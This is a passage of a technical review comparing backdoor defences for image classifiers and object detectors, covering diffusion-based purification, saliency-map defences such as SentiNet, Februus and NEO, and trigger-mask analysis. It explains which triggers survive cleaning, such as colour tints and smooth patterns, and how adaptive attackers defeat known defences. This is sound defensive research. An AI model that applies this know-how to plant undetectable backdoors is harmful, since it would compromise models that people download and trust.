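If a trigger can change any pixel, a defence can clean every pixel instead of searching for the trigger. The same procedure then applies to a blend, a warp or sample-specific noise, and the defender doesn't need a limit on trigger size like the 25% used in TRIM and BDMAE. Some of these defences don't use the classifier, so a misleading saliency map can't affect them.

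The drawback is that whole-image cleaning also damages every part of a clean image and then has to repair it, whereas Februus leaves everything outside the region it cuts out unchanged.

### Why restoration should return the object but not the trigger

Defences that clean the whole image usually blur it or add random noise until the trigger stops working, then restore the lost content with a generative model. Most recent defences use a diffusion model, which learns from many photographs to remove noise in small steps. It can generate a picture from pure noise or turn a damaged photograph into a plausible clean one.

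*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding noise to an image and then restoring it with a diffusion model should preserve the object better than the trigger. A backdoored classifier relies so heavily on the trigger that damaging the trigger stops it from controlling the prediction. The noise also damages the object, but enough of a bird, for example, remains to guide a diffusion model that has learned what birds look like. The diffusion model has not learned the trigger, so it has no basis for redrawing it.

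Their experiments support this explanation. Even a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces could clean CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, though accuracy fell somewhat. But when they trained the diffusion model on images that contained the BadNets patch, the attack still succeeded 99.76% of the time after cleaning, because restoration reproduces whatever the model learned as normal from its training images.

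DataElixir cleans training sets, not the inputs of a finished model. It puts each training image through five rounds of noise and restoration, keeps ten intermediate versions per round, and uses the poisoned model to label all 50. It flags an image as suspicious if these labels change during cleaning or all differ from the original label. Poisoned images come from many classes, so their new labels vary widely, which helps identify the target class. DataElixir then replaces the suspicious images in that class with cleaned versions and corrects their labels, so that the set can be used to train a new model.

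### Rebuilding a blurred image

ZIP, a defence by Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, works on inputs to a finished model. It blurs a picture by replacing each small block of pixels with its average. Call this operation $A$, and let $A^\dagger$ enlarge the result to full size by copying each average across its block. Any picture $x$ is then the sum of a coarse part and a detail part:

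$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x$$

Here $I$ is the operation that changes nothing. If a block holds two pixels of brightness 90 and 110, the coarse part is 100 and 100, and the detail is −10 and +10.

ZIP throws away the suspect picture's detail and has the diffusion model supply new detail. The model starts from random noise. At each denoising step, ZIP combines the model's current picture $x_{\text{model}}$ with the blurred input $x_A$:

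$$\hat{x} = A^\dagger x_A + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x_{\text{model}}$$

The first term keeps the objects in place and preserves their overall colours. Without it, the diffusion model might produce a sharp picture of something else.

Suppose the input is $x + p$, where $p$ is the trigger's change to each pixel. The blurred input is $A(x+p)$, so the coarse part includes $A^\dagger A p$, a blurred copy of the trigger. An ideal restoration would subtract this term, but the defender doesn't know $p$. Shi and colleagues leave it in, arguing that triggers are faint and consist mostly of fine detail that averaging removes. In their analysis, the final picture is the ideal clean image, plus $A^\dagger A p$, plus an error confined to the detail.

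ZIP loosens the constraint as denoising proceeds, giving increasing weight to the diffusion model's own picture, including its coarse part. The setting $\lambda$ controls this, and lower values give the model more freedom. Shi and colleagues used 2 against the blended attack and 10 against patches. The method is supposed to require no knowledge of the attack, but a defender without that knowledge couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way.

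ZIP's freedom to depart from the blurred image seems to matter. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the blended attack still succeeded 79.41% of the time after blurring alone. Adding DDNM, an existing restoration method based on the same decomposition, raised the rate to 93.37%, whereas ZIP lowered it to 8.35%. The trigger was random noise at a blend ratio of 0.2. Averaging 16 independent pixels reduces such noise to about a quarter of its strength, so a trace remains. Blending also reduces the photograph's contrast to 80% of its original level, which averaging does not undo. A restoration that stays faithful to the blurred image can preserve both the trace and the reduced contrast.

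*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) guides the restoration with a description of the picture. An image-tagging network first produces tags such as "church" and "sky", along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the picture and gives the blurred copy to the image generator Stable Diffusion, through an add-on network that makes the output follow the copy's layout. The tags act as a text prompt, and extra layers bring in the embeddings.

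The tagging network is separate from the backdoored classifier, so the trigger shouldn't have the same effect on it. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. The tagger added "daylight" and "lead to" to its list, but not "dog".

The tags and the embeddings both come from the picture before blurring, when any trigger is still intact. Yu and colleagues tested each kind of guidance on Imagenette, against a cartoon elephant blended into the whole image at a ratio of 0.1. With tags alone, attack success after cleaning was 0.31% and recovery accuracy was 60.22%. With embeddings alone, the figures were 6.96% and 72.58%, and with both kinds of guidance they were 6.11% and 77.65%. The embeddings may therefore restore a little of the trigger along with the object's details.

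### Weak noise everywhere and strong noise on visible triggers

In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) damage the image with noise instead of blur. They first tested ten triggers on CIFAR-10, recording how much noise it took to change the prediction. They scored each trigger's visibility as $v = (1 - \text{SSIM})/2$, using the same measure of structural similarity as BDMAE. All triggers with a visibility below 0.13 failed under light noise. The ones that resisted were more visible, so they should be easier to find.

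SampDetox begins by adding weak noise to the whole picture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

Here $x_0$ is the input and $z$ is random noise. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ increases, so more steps leave less of the image and more noise. The default is 20 steps, which a diffusion model then reverses.

Next, SampDetox compares the restored picture with the input, pixel by pixel. A visible trigger should have changed more than the clean content around it, because the diffusion model cannot reproduce the trigger. SampDetox then adds much stronger noise, up to 120 steps, to the pixels that changed most, and the model restores them again.

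SampDetox therefore still locates visible triggers, but it does so without the classifier's gradients or predictions, and the area it marks can be any size. Against SIG, an attack that lays stripes over the whole image, weak noise alone left attack success at 92.33%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 11.03%. Recovery accuracy was only 65.06%, probably because strong noise over so much of the picture also damaged the object.

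Adding noise at a single strength is less reliable against visible triggers. Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, which was designed to remove imperceptible perturbations by adding noise to the image and then restoring it, but attack success remained high.

### Triggers that survive the damage

The term $A^\dagger A p$ shows which triggers blurring removes. A colour shift of $t$ raises every block average by $t$, so $A^\dagger A p = t$ and blurring leaves the whole trigger in place.

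Averaging pixels in blocks weakens a low-frequency pattern only a little. In a row of four pixels, suppose a slow wave adds about +9, +4, −4 and −9, and a fast wave adds about +4, −9, +9 and −4. Averaging in pairs leaves changes of about 6.5 from the slow wave but less than 3 from the fast one. In a larger picture, a slow wave spans many blocks and loses even less.

Restoration is unlikely to correct such a trigger. A photograph with a slight yellow tint looks like one taken in evening light, and the diffusion model was trained on many of those. The argument that the trigger is absent from a generative model's training data holds for a strange sticker, but not for a change that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

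Noise has a similar weakness. If a defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 to each pixel of a 32 × 32 image, the average over all 1,024 pixels typically moves by only 25/32, or about 0.8, so a tint of 10 still stands out.

SampDetox's second stage would probably miss a tint as well. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows, and a uniform shift affects only brightness. For a grey area raised from 120 to 130, SSIM is about 2 × 120 × 130 / (120² + 130²) = 0.997, so the visibility is under 0.002. By that score, the tint counts as a faint trigger that light noise should destroy. But if the first restoration preserves the tint, the restored picture matches the input and the comparison flags nothing.

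Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, provide a direct test of the objection for smooth triggers. Their defence shrinks the picture, which averages away fine detail much as blurring does, and enlarges it with a network trained to add plausible detail. If the prediction doesn't change, a second stage divides the picture's frequencies into bands, removes one band at a time and checks the prediction after each. These are the attack success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

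| Trigger | No defence | Shrink and restore | With band removal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.9% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 100% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Reduced colour precision (BPP) | 100% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.9% | 95.3% | 22.6% |
| Smooth, low-frequency | 99.7% | 94.4% | 11.1% |

Shrinking and restoring the image barely affected SIG, the smooth striped trigger, probably because its stripes are wide enough for the smaller image to represent. Miah and Bi instead attribute its survival to high-frequency components, which is odd because shrinking removes the highest frequencies first. The band-removal stage still involves a search, but over frequencies instead of positions.

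Warp triggers did not survive shrinking and enlarging, probably because shrinking erases the exact positions of edges and the enlarging network then draws ordinary edges in their place. In Yang and colleagues' tests, weak noise and restoration alone reduced the success rate of ISSBA, which uses sample-specific noise, to 1.61%. So spreading a trigger over the whole image does not by itself protect it from cleaning.

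The evidence on smooth triggers conflicts, so a defence's success against one is poor evidence that it will work against another. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report that attack success fell to 3.02% with SampDetox and 5.85% with ZIP. Miah and Bi tested the same two defences against the same type of attack and found that 40.0% and 74.8% of attacks still worked, rising to 51.0% and 87.6% on German road signs. The attacker computes a smooth pattern for a particular classifier, so the two groups may have used patterns with different strengths or frequencies.

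DataElixir reduced the success rate of a smooth trigger to 4.61%, but this result comes from a model retrained on corrected labels. Even if traces of the trigger remained in the training images, the new model would have been unlikely to learn to associate them with the target class.

The main experiments with ZIP, SampDetox, SemPurify, DataElixir and Lite-BD include no triggers that are photo filters or uniform colour shifts. The closest is BPP, but it also uses dithering, which scatters small differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring removes that kind of fine detail. For colour triggers, the objection is therefore based on the arithmetic rather than these experiments.

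Other kinds of damage might work better against colour shifts. On CIFAR-10, ZIP combines blurring with conversion to greyscale, which replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with their average. A shift of (10, −5, 0) then becomes a rise in brightness of only 1.7. However, ZIP averages the greyscale estimate with the blurred one, which still has the tint. Greyscale conversion also does not help against a shift that raises all three colours equally. When Shi and colleagues used it alone against blended noise, attack success stayed at 99.40%.

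An attacker who knows the cleaning method can also train the backdoor to respond to whatever traces of the trigger survive it. Shi and colleagues simulated this by cleaning triggered images with ZIP, labelling them as the target class and adding them to the training set. When the attacker and defender both used blurring and greyscale, the attack succeeded on 79.89% of images with a patch trigger and 75.21% of images with a blended trigger. These rates fell to 18.47% and 28.83% when the defender switched to blurring alone, so keeping the choice of transformation secret gives the defender some protection.

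### Too weak or too strong

Even when blurring or noise can break a trigger, the defender has to decide how much to use. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) describes this as a dilemma, because weak damage leaves the trigger working and strong damage destroys detail that the model needs. Tests of ZIP and SampDetox at different strengths show both effects. The ZIP rows are for blended noise on Imagenette, and the SampDetox rows are averages over five faint triggers on CIFAR-10, without the second stage.

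| Defence and strength | Attack success | Recovery accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, blocks of 2 × 2 pixels | 26.11% | 63.46% | 84.05% |
| ZIP, blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 8.35% | 78.36% | 81.42% |
| ZIP, blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | 7.69% | 67.13% | 71.03% |
| SampDetox, 5 noise steps | 27.58% | 62.48% | 92.07% |
| SampDetox, 20 noise steps | 1.73% | 86.43% | 90.65% |
| SampDetox, 40 noise steps | 1.72% | 83.01% | 82.30% |

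Both defences have a workable middle setting here, and going beyond it lowers accuracy while barely reducing attack success. But the best setting depends on the trigger. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to using one global procedure for every trigger, and instead deals with triggers in order of visibility.

The dilemma is worse for object detectors, which have to find and outline many objects. Zeng, Duan and colleagues tested patch triggers on these models, including one that made objects disappear from the output. A moderate blur reduced that attack's success rate from 99.9% to 34.5%, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision from 52.4% to 42.8%. This score measures how well the detector classifies and locates objects. Restoring the images brought it back to 51.5%, with attack success at 30.0%. Adding artificial snow preserved precision but hardly affected the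 attack.

ODPure damages copies of the image in 15 ways, at three strengths each, rather than choosing a single setting. It restores all 45 copies and runs the detector on each. It keeps an object only if enough detections agree, at least ten by default. Real objects tend to reappear in most copies, while the trigger's effects vary from copy to copy. This reduced the disappearance attack's success rate to 25.4%, with a precision of 54.1%.

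A plain white patch was harder to remove than a chessboard pattern. In an attack that made the detector mislabel objects, 62.3% of attempts using the white patch still succeeded after cleaning, compared with 1.5% of those using a larger chessboard. Zeng, Duan and colleagues suggest that the patch has no texture for the damage to disrupt, and that the diffusion model may restore it as part of the scene. *BadToken* (2025) also found that patch triggers could survive ZIP in an image-captioning model.

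No amount of blurring removes a tint trigger. The tint raises a block's average by the same $t$ whether the block holds 4 pixels or 64, so stronger blurring only removes more of the object.

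## What the reported failures of SentiNet, Februus and NEO tested

Papers that introduce whole-image triggers often report that an existing defence fails against them. A full test involves running clean and triggered images through every step of the defence and counting how many attacks still work. Some papers instead show Grad-CAM heatmaps for a few triggered images and argue from these that a defence built on such maps would fail. This tests only the first step of SentiNet and Februus, and it doesn't test NEO at all, because NEO uses no saliency map.

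### The heatmaps in the WaNet paper

Nguyen and Tran ran four complete defences against their warping attack, but SentiNet, Februus and NEO were not among them. One was STRIP, which mixes the input with clean images. The others were:

- **Neural Cleanse**, which computes the smallest patch that would send clean images to each class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, which gives an anomaly score above 2. WaNet models scored below 2 on all four datasets.
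- **Fine-Pruning**, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. However many neurons the researchers removed, clean accuracy was never considerably higher than attack success.
- **Spectral Signatures**, which looks for traces of poisoned examples in the network's internal representations. With 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, the two groups overlapped completely.

These tests could have detected the attack, and one did. Neural Cleanse detected the WaNet models that Nguyen and Tran trained without the "noise" mode, because those models had learned pixel-level side effects of the warp.

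The Grad-CAM evidence is much more limited. Nguyen and Tran observe that their backdoored model's heatmaps look like a clean model's, but they don't measure how far the maps differ or apply a mask to the images. They rely on earlier papers for the claim that Grad-CAM exposes patches.

Nguyen and Tran describe NEO and Februus in their review of defences, and they write that no existing algorithm can recognise or mitigate their backdoor. They say both methods verify a suspect region by inserting it into clean images, but only NEO does this. Februus inpaints the region without any such check. Their claim about these two defences is therefore a prediction from the defences' design, though probably a correct one.

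### A faint patch and a stronger whole-image trigger

Li and colleagues discuss their attack's resistance to SentiNet, but their test again consists of Grad-CAM pictures. They describe SentiNet as finding regions shared by the heatmaps of different images. This description omits SentiNet's transplant test, its control with an inert pattern, and the boundary it uses to separate attacks from clean inputs.

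The pictures still provide a useful comparison. Li and colleagues poisoned the same type of network at the same rate with three triggers: a solid square in the corner, the same square at 10% opacity, and their own sample-specific noise. Grad-CAM highlighted both squares but not the noise.

The evidence suggests that Grad-CAM missed the noise because it was spread across the image, not because it was faint. Grad-CAM located the faint square, which is the faintest of the three triggers by both of Li and colleagues' measures. The typical change to a pixel inside the square is only slightly larger than the typical change across the noisy image, but the square covers less than 1% of the picture.

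The triggers also differ in that the square is the same in every image, while the noise changes. Grad-CAM examines one image at a time, so this variation shouldn't affect a single map directly, but it may affect what the network learns. A network can recognise a fixed square by its shape, but to detect the noise, it has to pick up traces of a hidden string that look different in each picture. Testing a fixed noise pattern of the same strength, spread over the whole image, would separate the two explanations.

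An experiment in the appendix comes close to this. Li and colleagues adapted an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to push many images towards one class. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, and they report that Grad-CAM identified the trigger "stably". They do not say how much of the image the perturbation covered. If it covered the whole image, the result would show that a spread-out trigger can produce consistent heatmaps as long as its pattern is fixed. SentiNet and Februus would still need those heatmaps to mark an area small enough to cut out.

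Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG-16 and again found that Grad-CAM missed the noise and that its maps differed greatly between triggered images. They present these results as example pictures and don't report how often Grad-CAM found each trigger.

### A normal-looking heatmap can be accurate

Resemblance to a clean model's heatmap is a weak criterion for deciding that a saliency map missed a trigger. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, attacked a network that separates real photographs of faces from generated ones, making it classify generated faces with a trigger as real. Their triggers are features of the generated face, such as a broad smile or a slightly rough skin texture found by optimisation.

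Grad-CAM highlighted the mouth when the trigger was the smile, and the entire face when it was the skin texture. Han and colleagues count both results as evidence of stealth because the highlighted areas look natural, whereas a white square in the corner produced a hot spot outside the face.

But the saliency map for the smile was correct. A person might see nothing odd in it, but Februus would cut out the mouth regardless of how it looks and inpaint a new one. The new mouth would probably smile less broadly, because the inpainter learned from clean faces. The skin texture better illustrates the problem with whole-image triggers, because an accurate map of it covers everything the classifier needs to see.

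The same distinction applies to WaNet. Since a warp acts mainly along edges, a map centred on the object may correctly show which area the network used. The pictures alone don't show whether the map is accurate, because no one removed the highlighted area and checked whether the prediction changed.

### Saliency maps also miss patches

If Grad-CAM reliably found compact triggers, its failure to find one would be good evidence that the trigger was spread out. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested this in *What Do You See?* using patches in known positions. They backdoored 36 ImageNet models based on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and applied seven saliency methods to triggered images. Half of the models had a single target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The largest covers only about 7% of a 224-pixel-wide image.

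For each heatmap, Lin and colleagues drew a box around the most salient area and replaced its contents with pixels from the original, trigger-free picture. They then counted how many images the model assigned to their true class. This is easier than the task Februus has to perform, because a real defence has no access to the original. The table compares Grad-CAM with LIME, a slower method that hides parts of the image, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results.

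| Network | Trigger position | Grad-CAM: images recovered (20, 40, 60 pixels) | LIME: images recovered (20, 40, 60 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Corner | 63%, 13%, 24% | 98%, 75%, 60% |
| VGG-16 | Random | 51%, 58%, 22% | 93%, 89%, 68% |
| ResNet-50 | Corner | 100%, 100%, 92% | 97%, 68%, 81% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 97%, 91%, 47% | 98%, 98%, 69% |
| AlexNet | Corner | 49%, 63%, 57% | 86%, 86%, 60% |
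| AlexNet | Random | 44%, 61%, 40% | 91%, 88%, 64% |

Grad-CAM located the trigger well on ResNet-50, except when the largest square was placed in random positions. On VGG-16 and AlexNet it often marked only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the square was enough to keep the attack working. This fits the algebra of Grad-CAM, which is exact for the final layers of ResNet-50 but not for those of VGG-16 and AlexNet.

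Images can recover even when the trigger is located imprecisely. For the 20-pixel square in the corner, every image recovered, although the box from Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had an overlap score of only 0.16. The score is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. If the box contained the whole trigger, it was about six times as large. Replacing that much of the picture is harmless when the replacement pixels are genuine, but an inpainter would have to generate them.

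*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports a less favourable result, also involving ResNets. The attack uses a patch 30 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, that never appears during training. The attacker very slightly alters pictures of the target class until the network's internal features for them resemble those for a different object with the patch on it. The pictures keep their correct labels, so training on them teaches the network to associate the patch's features with the target class.

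The defence places a black square of the same size as the trigger over the hottest point of the heatmap. These are the averages over ten pairs of source and target classes:

| Network | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |
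| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| PatchConv (transformer) | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% → 31.0% | 85.3% → 74.2% |

On the three convolutional networks, the square hid part of the object and left the trigger in place. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that transformers use their input differently from convolutional networks. However, they used Grad-CAM and a related gradient method for the convolutional networks, and a method based on attention weights for the transformers. The difference could come from the saliency method as well as from the network.

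Whether Grad-CAM locates a trigger also depends on how the model was trained. Li and colleagues adapted the same hidden-trigger attack to ResNet-18 but no longer required correct labels. Attack success rose to 99.8%, and Grad-CAM located the block accurately. Subramanya and colleagues kept the labels correct and trained only the final layer, and their maps missed a similar block on the same type of network. So Grad-CAM can miss a compact trigger even on a ResNet if the model learned the backdoor indirectly.

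These results weaken the evidence from the WaNet heatmaps more than the evidence from Li and colleagues' heatmaps. Nguyen and Tran compare their heatmaps only with those of clean models, so a reader can't tell whether Grad-CAM would have found a patch on the same networks. Li and colleagues show that Grad-CAM found patches on their own networks, including a very faint one.

### A complete run of Februus

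Wang and colleagues tested the full Februus defense against a whole-image trigger, the faint pattern of middle and high frequencies from their attack, FTrojan. The trigger's peak signal-to-noise ratio on small images is 40.9. They used the official Februus code with its default settings.

| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 88.62% → 72.82% | 97.56% → 22.15% |
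| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 99.55% → 76.73% | 86.42% → 10.60% |

In their own tests with patch triggers, Doan and colleagues reduced attack success to 0.25% or less on both datasets, with clean accuracy above 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger being spread across the image. They say that Februus cannot locate a suspicious area, often removes a large part of the image and then distorts the image when repairing it.

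This may explain the results on triggered images, but not the drop in clean accuracy, because clean images have no trigger to search for. Guessing among ten equally common classes would give about 10% accuracy, so an accuracy of 10.60% means Februus had destroyed nearly all the useful content of the clean images.

The default settings are a likely cause. Doan and colleagues tuned Februus's sensitivity parameter for each task so that clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and they would have rejected a setting that lowered it by 75 points. Wang and colleagues used a different network, with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, whose heatmaps may be broader. The road signs may have been a second mismatch, because Wang and colleagues evened out the lighting in the photographs before training. An inpainter trained on unprocessed photographs would fill the holes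 with the wrong brightness.

The collapse also makes the attack success figures hard to interpret. Suppose the damage caused the CIFAR-10 network to assign 77% of images to the target class, whether or not they had carried a trigger, and to classify the rest at random. Attack success would then be close to the reported 76.73% and clean accuracy would be about 10%, even if Februus had removed the trigger completely. The road-sign figures could have the same explanation, because Februus left 77.85% of the clean signs misclassified, possibly all as the target class. Wang and colleagues do not report the share of clean images classified as the target class, which would show whether this happened.

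A tuned version of Februus would probably fail in a different way. To keep clean accuracy within two points, it would have to remove less of each image, which would leave more of the trigger intact. Attack success might then stay near its original level. The argument from spread predicts this result, but this experiment doesn't show it.

### Runs whose names suggest larger triggers

Some other complete runs do not involve whole-image triggers, although they appear to. When Sun and colleagues ran their modified Februus, the attack they called Blended used only a faint patch in a corner. They report that Februus successfully purified the triggered images. This is useful evidence about patches, and it also shows that a competently configured Februus can work outside the laboratory that developed it.

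*TrojanZoo* contains the broadest test of NEO, with eight attacks, ten backdoored models for each setting, and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model. One attack imitates a reflection in a window. In the original version, the reflection covers a much larger part of the picture than an ordinary patch does, but *TrojanZoo* confines it to a small mask, like the other triggers in the benchmark.

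### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table shows the evidence for each defence and trigger family. A heatmap counts as evidence for both SentiNet and Februus, because both start from a Grad-CAM map. "Nothing found" means that no published test was found, although one may exist. In particular, the experiments by Do and colleagues with a reimplemented Februus may include blended triggers.

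| Defence | Blended across the image | Warping | Sample-specific noise | Colour | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Probably heatmap only (Han and colleagues) | Heatmap only (Nguyen and Tran) | Heatmap only (Li and colleagues) | Nothing found | Probably heatmap only (Han and colleagues) |
| Februus | Probably heatmap only (Han and colleagues) | Heatmap only (Nguyen and Tran) | Heatmap only (Li and colleagues) | Nothing found | Probably heatmap only; complete run on middle and high frequencies (Wang and colleagues) |
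| NEO | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

The entries marked "probably" are based on Han and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps from several existing attacks. The comparison includes a cartoon blended across the face at a ratio of 0.1 and a pattern of smooth stripes, but they discuss only the corner square individually.

FTrojan is in the low-frequency column because that is the closest match, but it fits only loosely. In Wang and colleagues' tests, low-frequency triggers worked poorly for this attack. One succeeded on only 44.71% of road signs, while a high-frequency trigger succeeded on 98.73%. Their Februus result is therefore weak evidence about smooth triggers, which an inpainter is more likely to reproduce.

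### What a NEO failure would show

The gap in the NEO row is the most serious because NEO tests the model's behaviour directly. Grad-CAM may miss a trigger because of the trigger itself, the network's architecture, the way the model learned the backdoor or the saliency method. If the prediction stays the same wherever NEO places its blocker, then covering any one square of that size with that colour is not enough to stop the attack, whatever a heatmap shows.

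NEO's standard search is not thorough enough to establish this, because it tries at most 400 random positions. An exhaustive search would be practical on small images. A blocker 10 pixels wide covers about 10% of a CIFAR-10 image and has 23 × 23 = 529 possible positions. On an image 224 pixels wide, a blocker of the same relative size has about 24,000 positions, but neighboring positions overlap almost completely, so a coarser grid would miss little.

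The researchers would also need to record whether NEO failed at the search or at the confirmation step. In the road-sign test by Udeshi and colleagues, the search missed 10 of the 50 triggered images, and the confirmation step wrongly rejected two of the 40 it had found. Only the 10 search failures could be evidence that blocking a region does not work.

Udeshi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from one class. NEO's blocker worked, but the original version could not detect this backdoor because its confirmation step pasted the trigger onto pictures from classes where the trigger had no effect. They changed the step to use pictures from the class that the model predicted once the trigger was covered. NEO then detected all of the triggered digits and 91% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images.

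The same could happen with a warp. Covering part of a warped image might disrupt the backdoor and restore the true class, but pasting the covered pixels into another image would not warp that image, so NEO would classify the region as harmless. NEO would then miss the attack even though its search had found a region worth removing. Such a result would count against the view that no removable region exists.

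If the trigger is a colour filter, an unchanged prediction at every position would be ambiguous, because NEO's blocker takes on the tint and may hide the object without hiding the trigger. Repeating the search with blockers in several unrelated colours would show whether the blocker's colour was responsible.

### Failures outside the declared scope

Triggers like these are outside the declared scope of all three defences, so a failure on a warp or on sample-specific noise does not contradict anything in the original papers. Describing such an attack as having "resistance to SentiNet" is misleading, because Chou and colleagues did not set out to stop attacks of this kind.

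The exclusion is less clear for FTrojan. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could print its fixed pattern on a transparent film. That might make it the kind of physical, reusable trigger that Februus is meant to handle. Sample-specific noise is further from the physical attacks that Februus addresses, because a computer has to process each photograph.

It is fair to judge the claims made for SentiNet, Februus and NEO within these limits, but the limits do not protect someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger. The attacker can read the same papers and choose a trigger that the defence misses. If the defence reports nothing, the model's owner therefore cannot conclude that the model is safe.

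The defences also differ in how they affect ordinary pictures when the model's trigger is outside their scope. SentiNet and NEO leave an image alone unless they flag it, so their drawbacks are little more than the usual false alarms and computing time. Februus repaints every picture, so it lowers clean accuracy even when it cannot remove the trigger.

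## How much of a whole-image trigger the model needs

A trigger can change every pixel in an image while the model responds to only some of the changes. Training only requires the model to tell triggered images from clean ones, and a small part of the trigger may be enough for that. How much of the trigger a defence has to remove therefore depends on the trained model as well as on the trigger.

### The same warp with and without noise mode

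Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet models with and without noise mode, which adds correctly labelled images with slightly different warps. Clean accuracy and attack success were similar either way. They then compared the smallest patterns that Neural Cleanse found for the target class.

For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the pattern for a clean model was roughly airplane-shaped and large enough to overwrite the content of any picture. The backdoored model trained without noise mode gave scattered points, a pattern so small that Neural Cleanse flagged the model. The one trained with noise mode gave a pattern that looked like the clean model's. Nguyen and Tran found the same difference on handwritten digits and road signs, and with a second target class. They left out faces because even clean models gave patterns too sparse to compare.

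Nguyen and Tran take the scattered points as a sign of the pixel-level side effects that noise mode is meant to suppress. Without noise mode, these side effects occur only in images labelled with the target class, so the model can rely on them alone. Noise mode probably produces similar effects in correctly labelled images too, so they no longer identify the target class.

The warp covers the whole image in both cases, but scattered points can activate one backdoor but not the other. Training therefore partly determines how much of a trigger a model relies on.

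Neural Cleanse paints fixed colours at fixed positions and cannot warp an image, so it would not find a small warped area even if one were enough to activate the noise-mode backdoor. The test also doesn't show whether erasing a few points from a warped image would deactivate the other backdoor.

Results labelled "WaNet" can therefore describe quite different models. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) includes ImageNet tests with a noise rate of zero and a 224 × 224 grid of control points, one for every pixel. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) keeps noise mode and uses true labels on an additional 20% of samples that carry the trigger.

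### The smallest mask that keeps the prediction

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, start from a triggered image and look for the smallest part of it that gives the same output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, finds a mask $m$ by solving

$$\arg\min_m \; \|f(x) - f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,TV(m), \qquad x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m) \odot \delta$$

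The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with a random colour $\delta$, and a value in between mixes the two. The function $f$ returns either the class scores or the features of the last convolutional layer.

The first term penalises any change in this output. The second is the sum of the mask values, which favours small masks. The third, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the balance between the terms.

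The optimisation takes 100 steps per image and fills the removed area with a new random colour at each step. When Huang and colleagues used black instead, the mask left out the dark pixels of a black-and-white patch, because replacing black with black does not change the image.

They applied the method to ResNet-18 models backdoored with 11 different attacks on CIFAR-10. For a clean image, the mask covered much of the main object. For the three attacks that use patches or scattered pixels, the mask marked the key part of the trigger. For the other eight attacks, which change the whole image with triggers such as the cartoon blend, stripes, a photo filter, a smooth pattern and a warp, the masks were sparse and mostly away from the object.

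Huang and colleagues call these masks "small" because the mask values have a low sum, but the masks covered about 40% of the image, or roughly 410 of its 1,024 pixels, counting every pixel with a mask value above 0.05. That is well above the 25% limit that TRIM and BDMAE place on the area they repair.

Huang and colleagues also made training images with the trigger inside the mask and clean pixels everywhere else. Models trained on these images were about as vulnerable as before, and attack success rose slightly for three triggers, including the stripes and the warp. So training on about 40% of a trigger is enough to implant the backdoor. But the test images carried the full trigger, so this experiment doesn't show that a model trained on the full trigger would respond to 40% of it.

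The evidence for this comes from the optimisation, which makes the two outputs more similar but does not guarantee the same prediction. The optimisation also replaces much of the object, so less of it remains to counteract the trigger than in a complete photograph.

The warp result is also weak evidence about WaNet with noise mode, which Huang and colleagues left out because they assumed an attacker who can only poison data. Without noise mode the original settings were too weak, so they increased the control grid from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 points. On an image 32 pixels wide, that gives every pixel its own random displacement, which is closer to noise than to a smooth stretch. Small masks are unsurprising for a model trained on such a trigger.

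### Mask size as a detector

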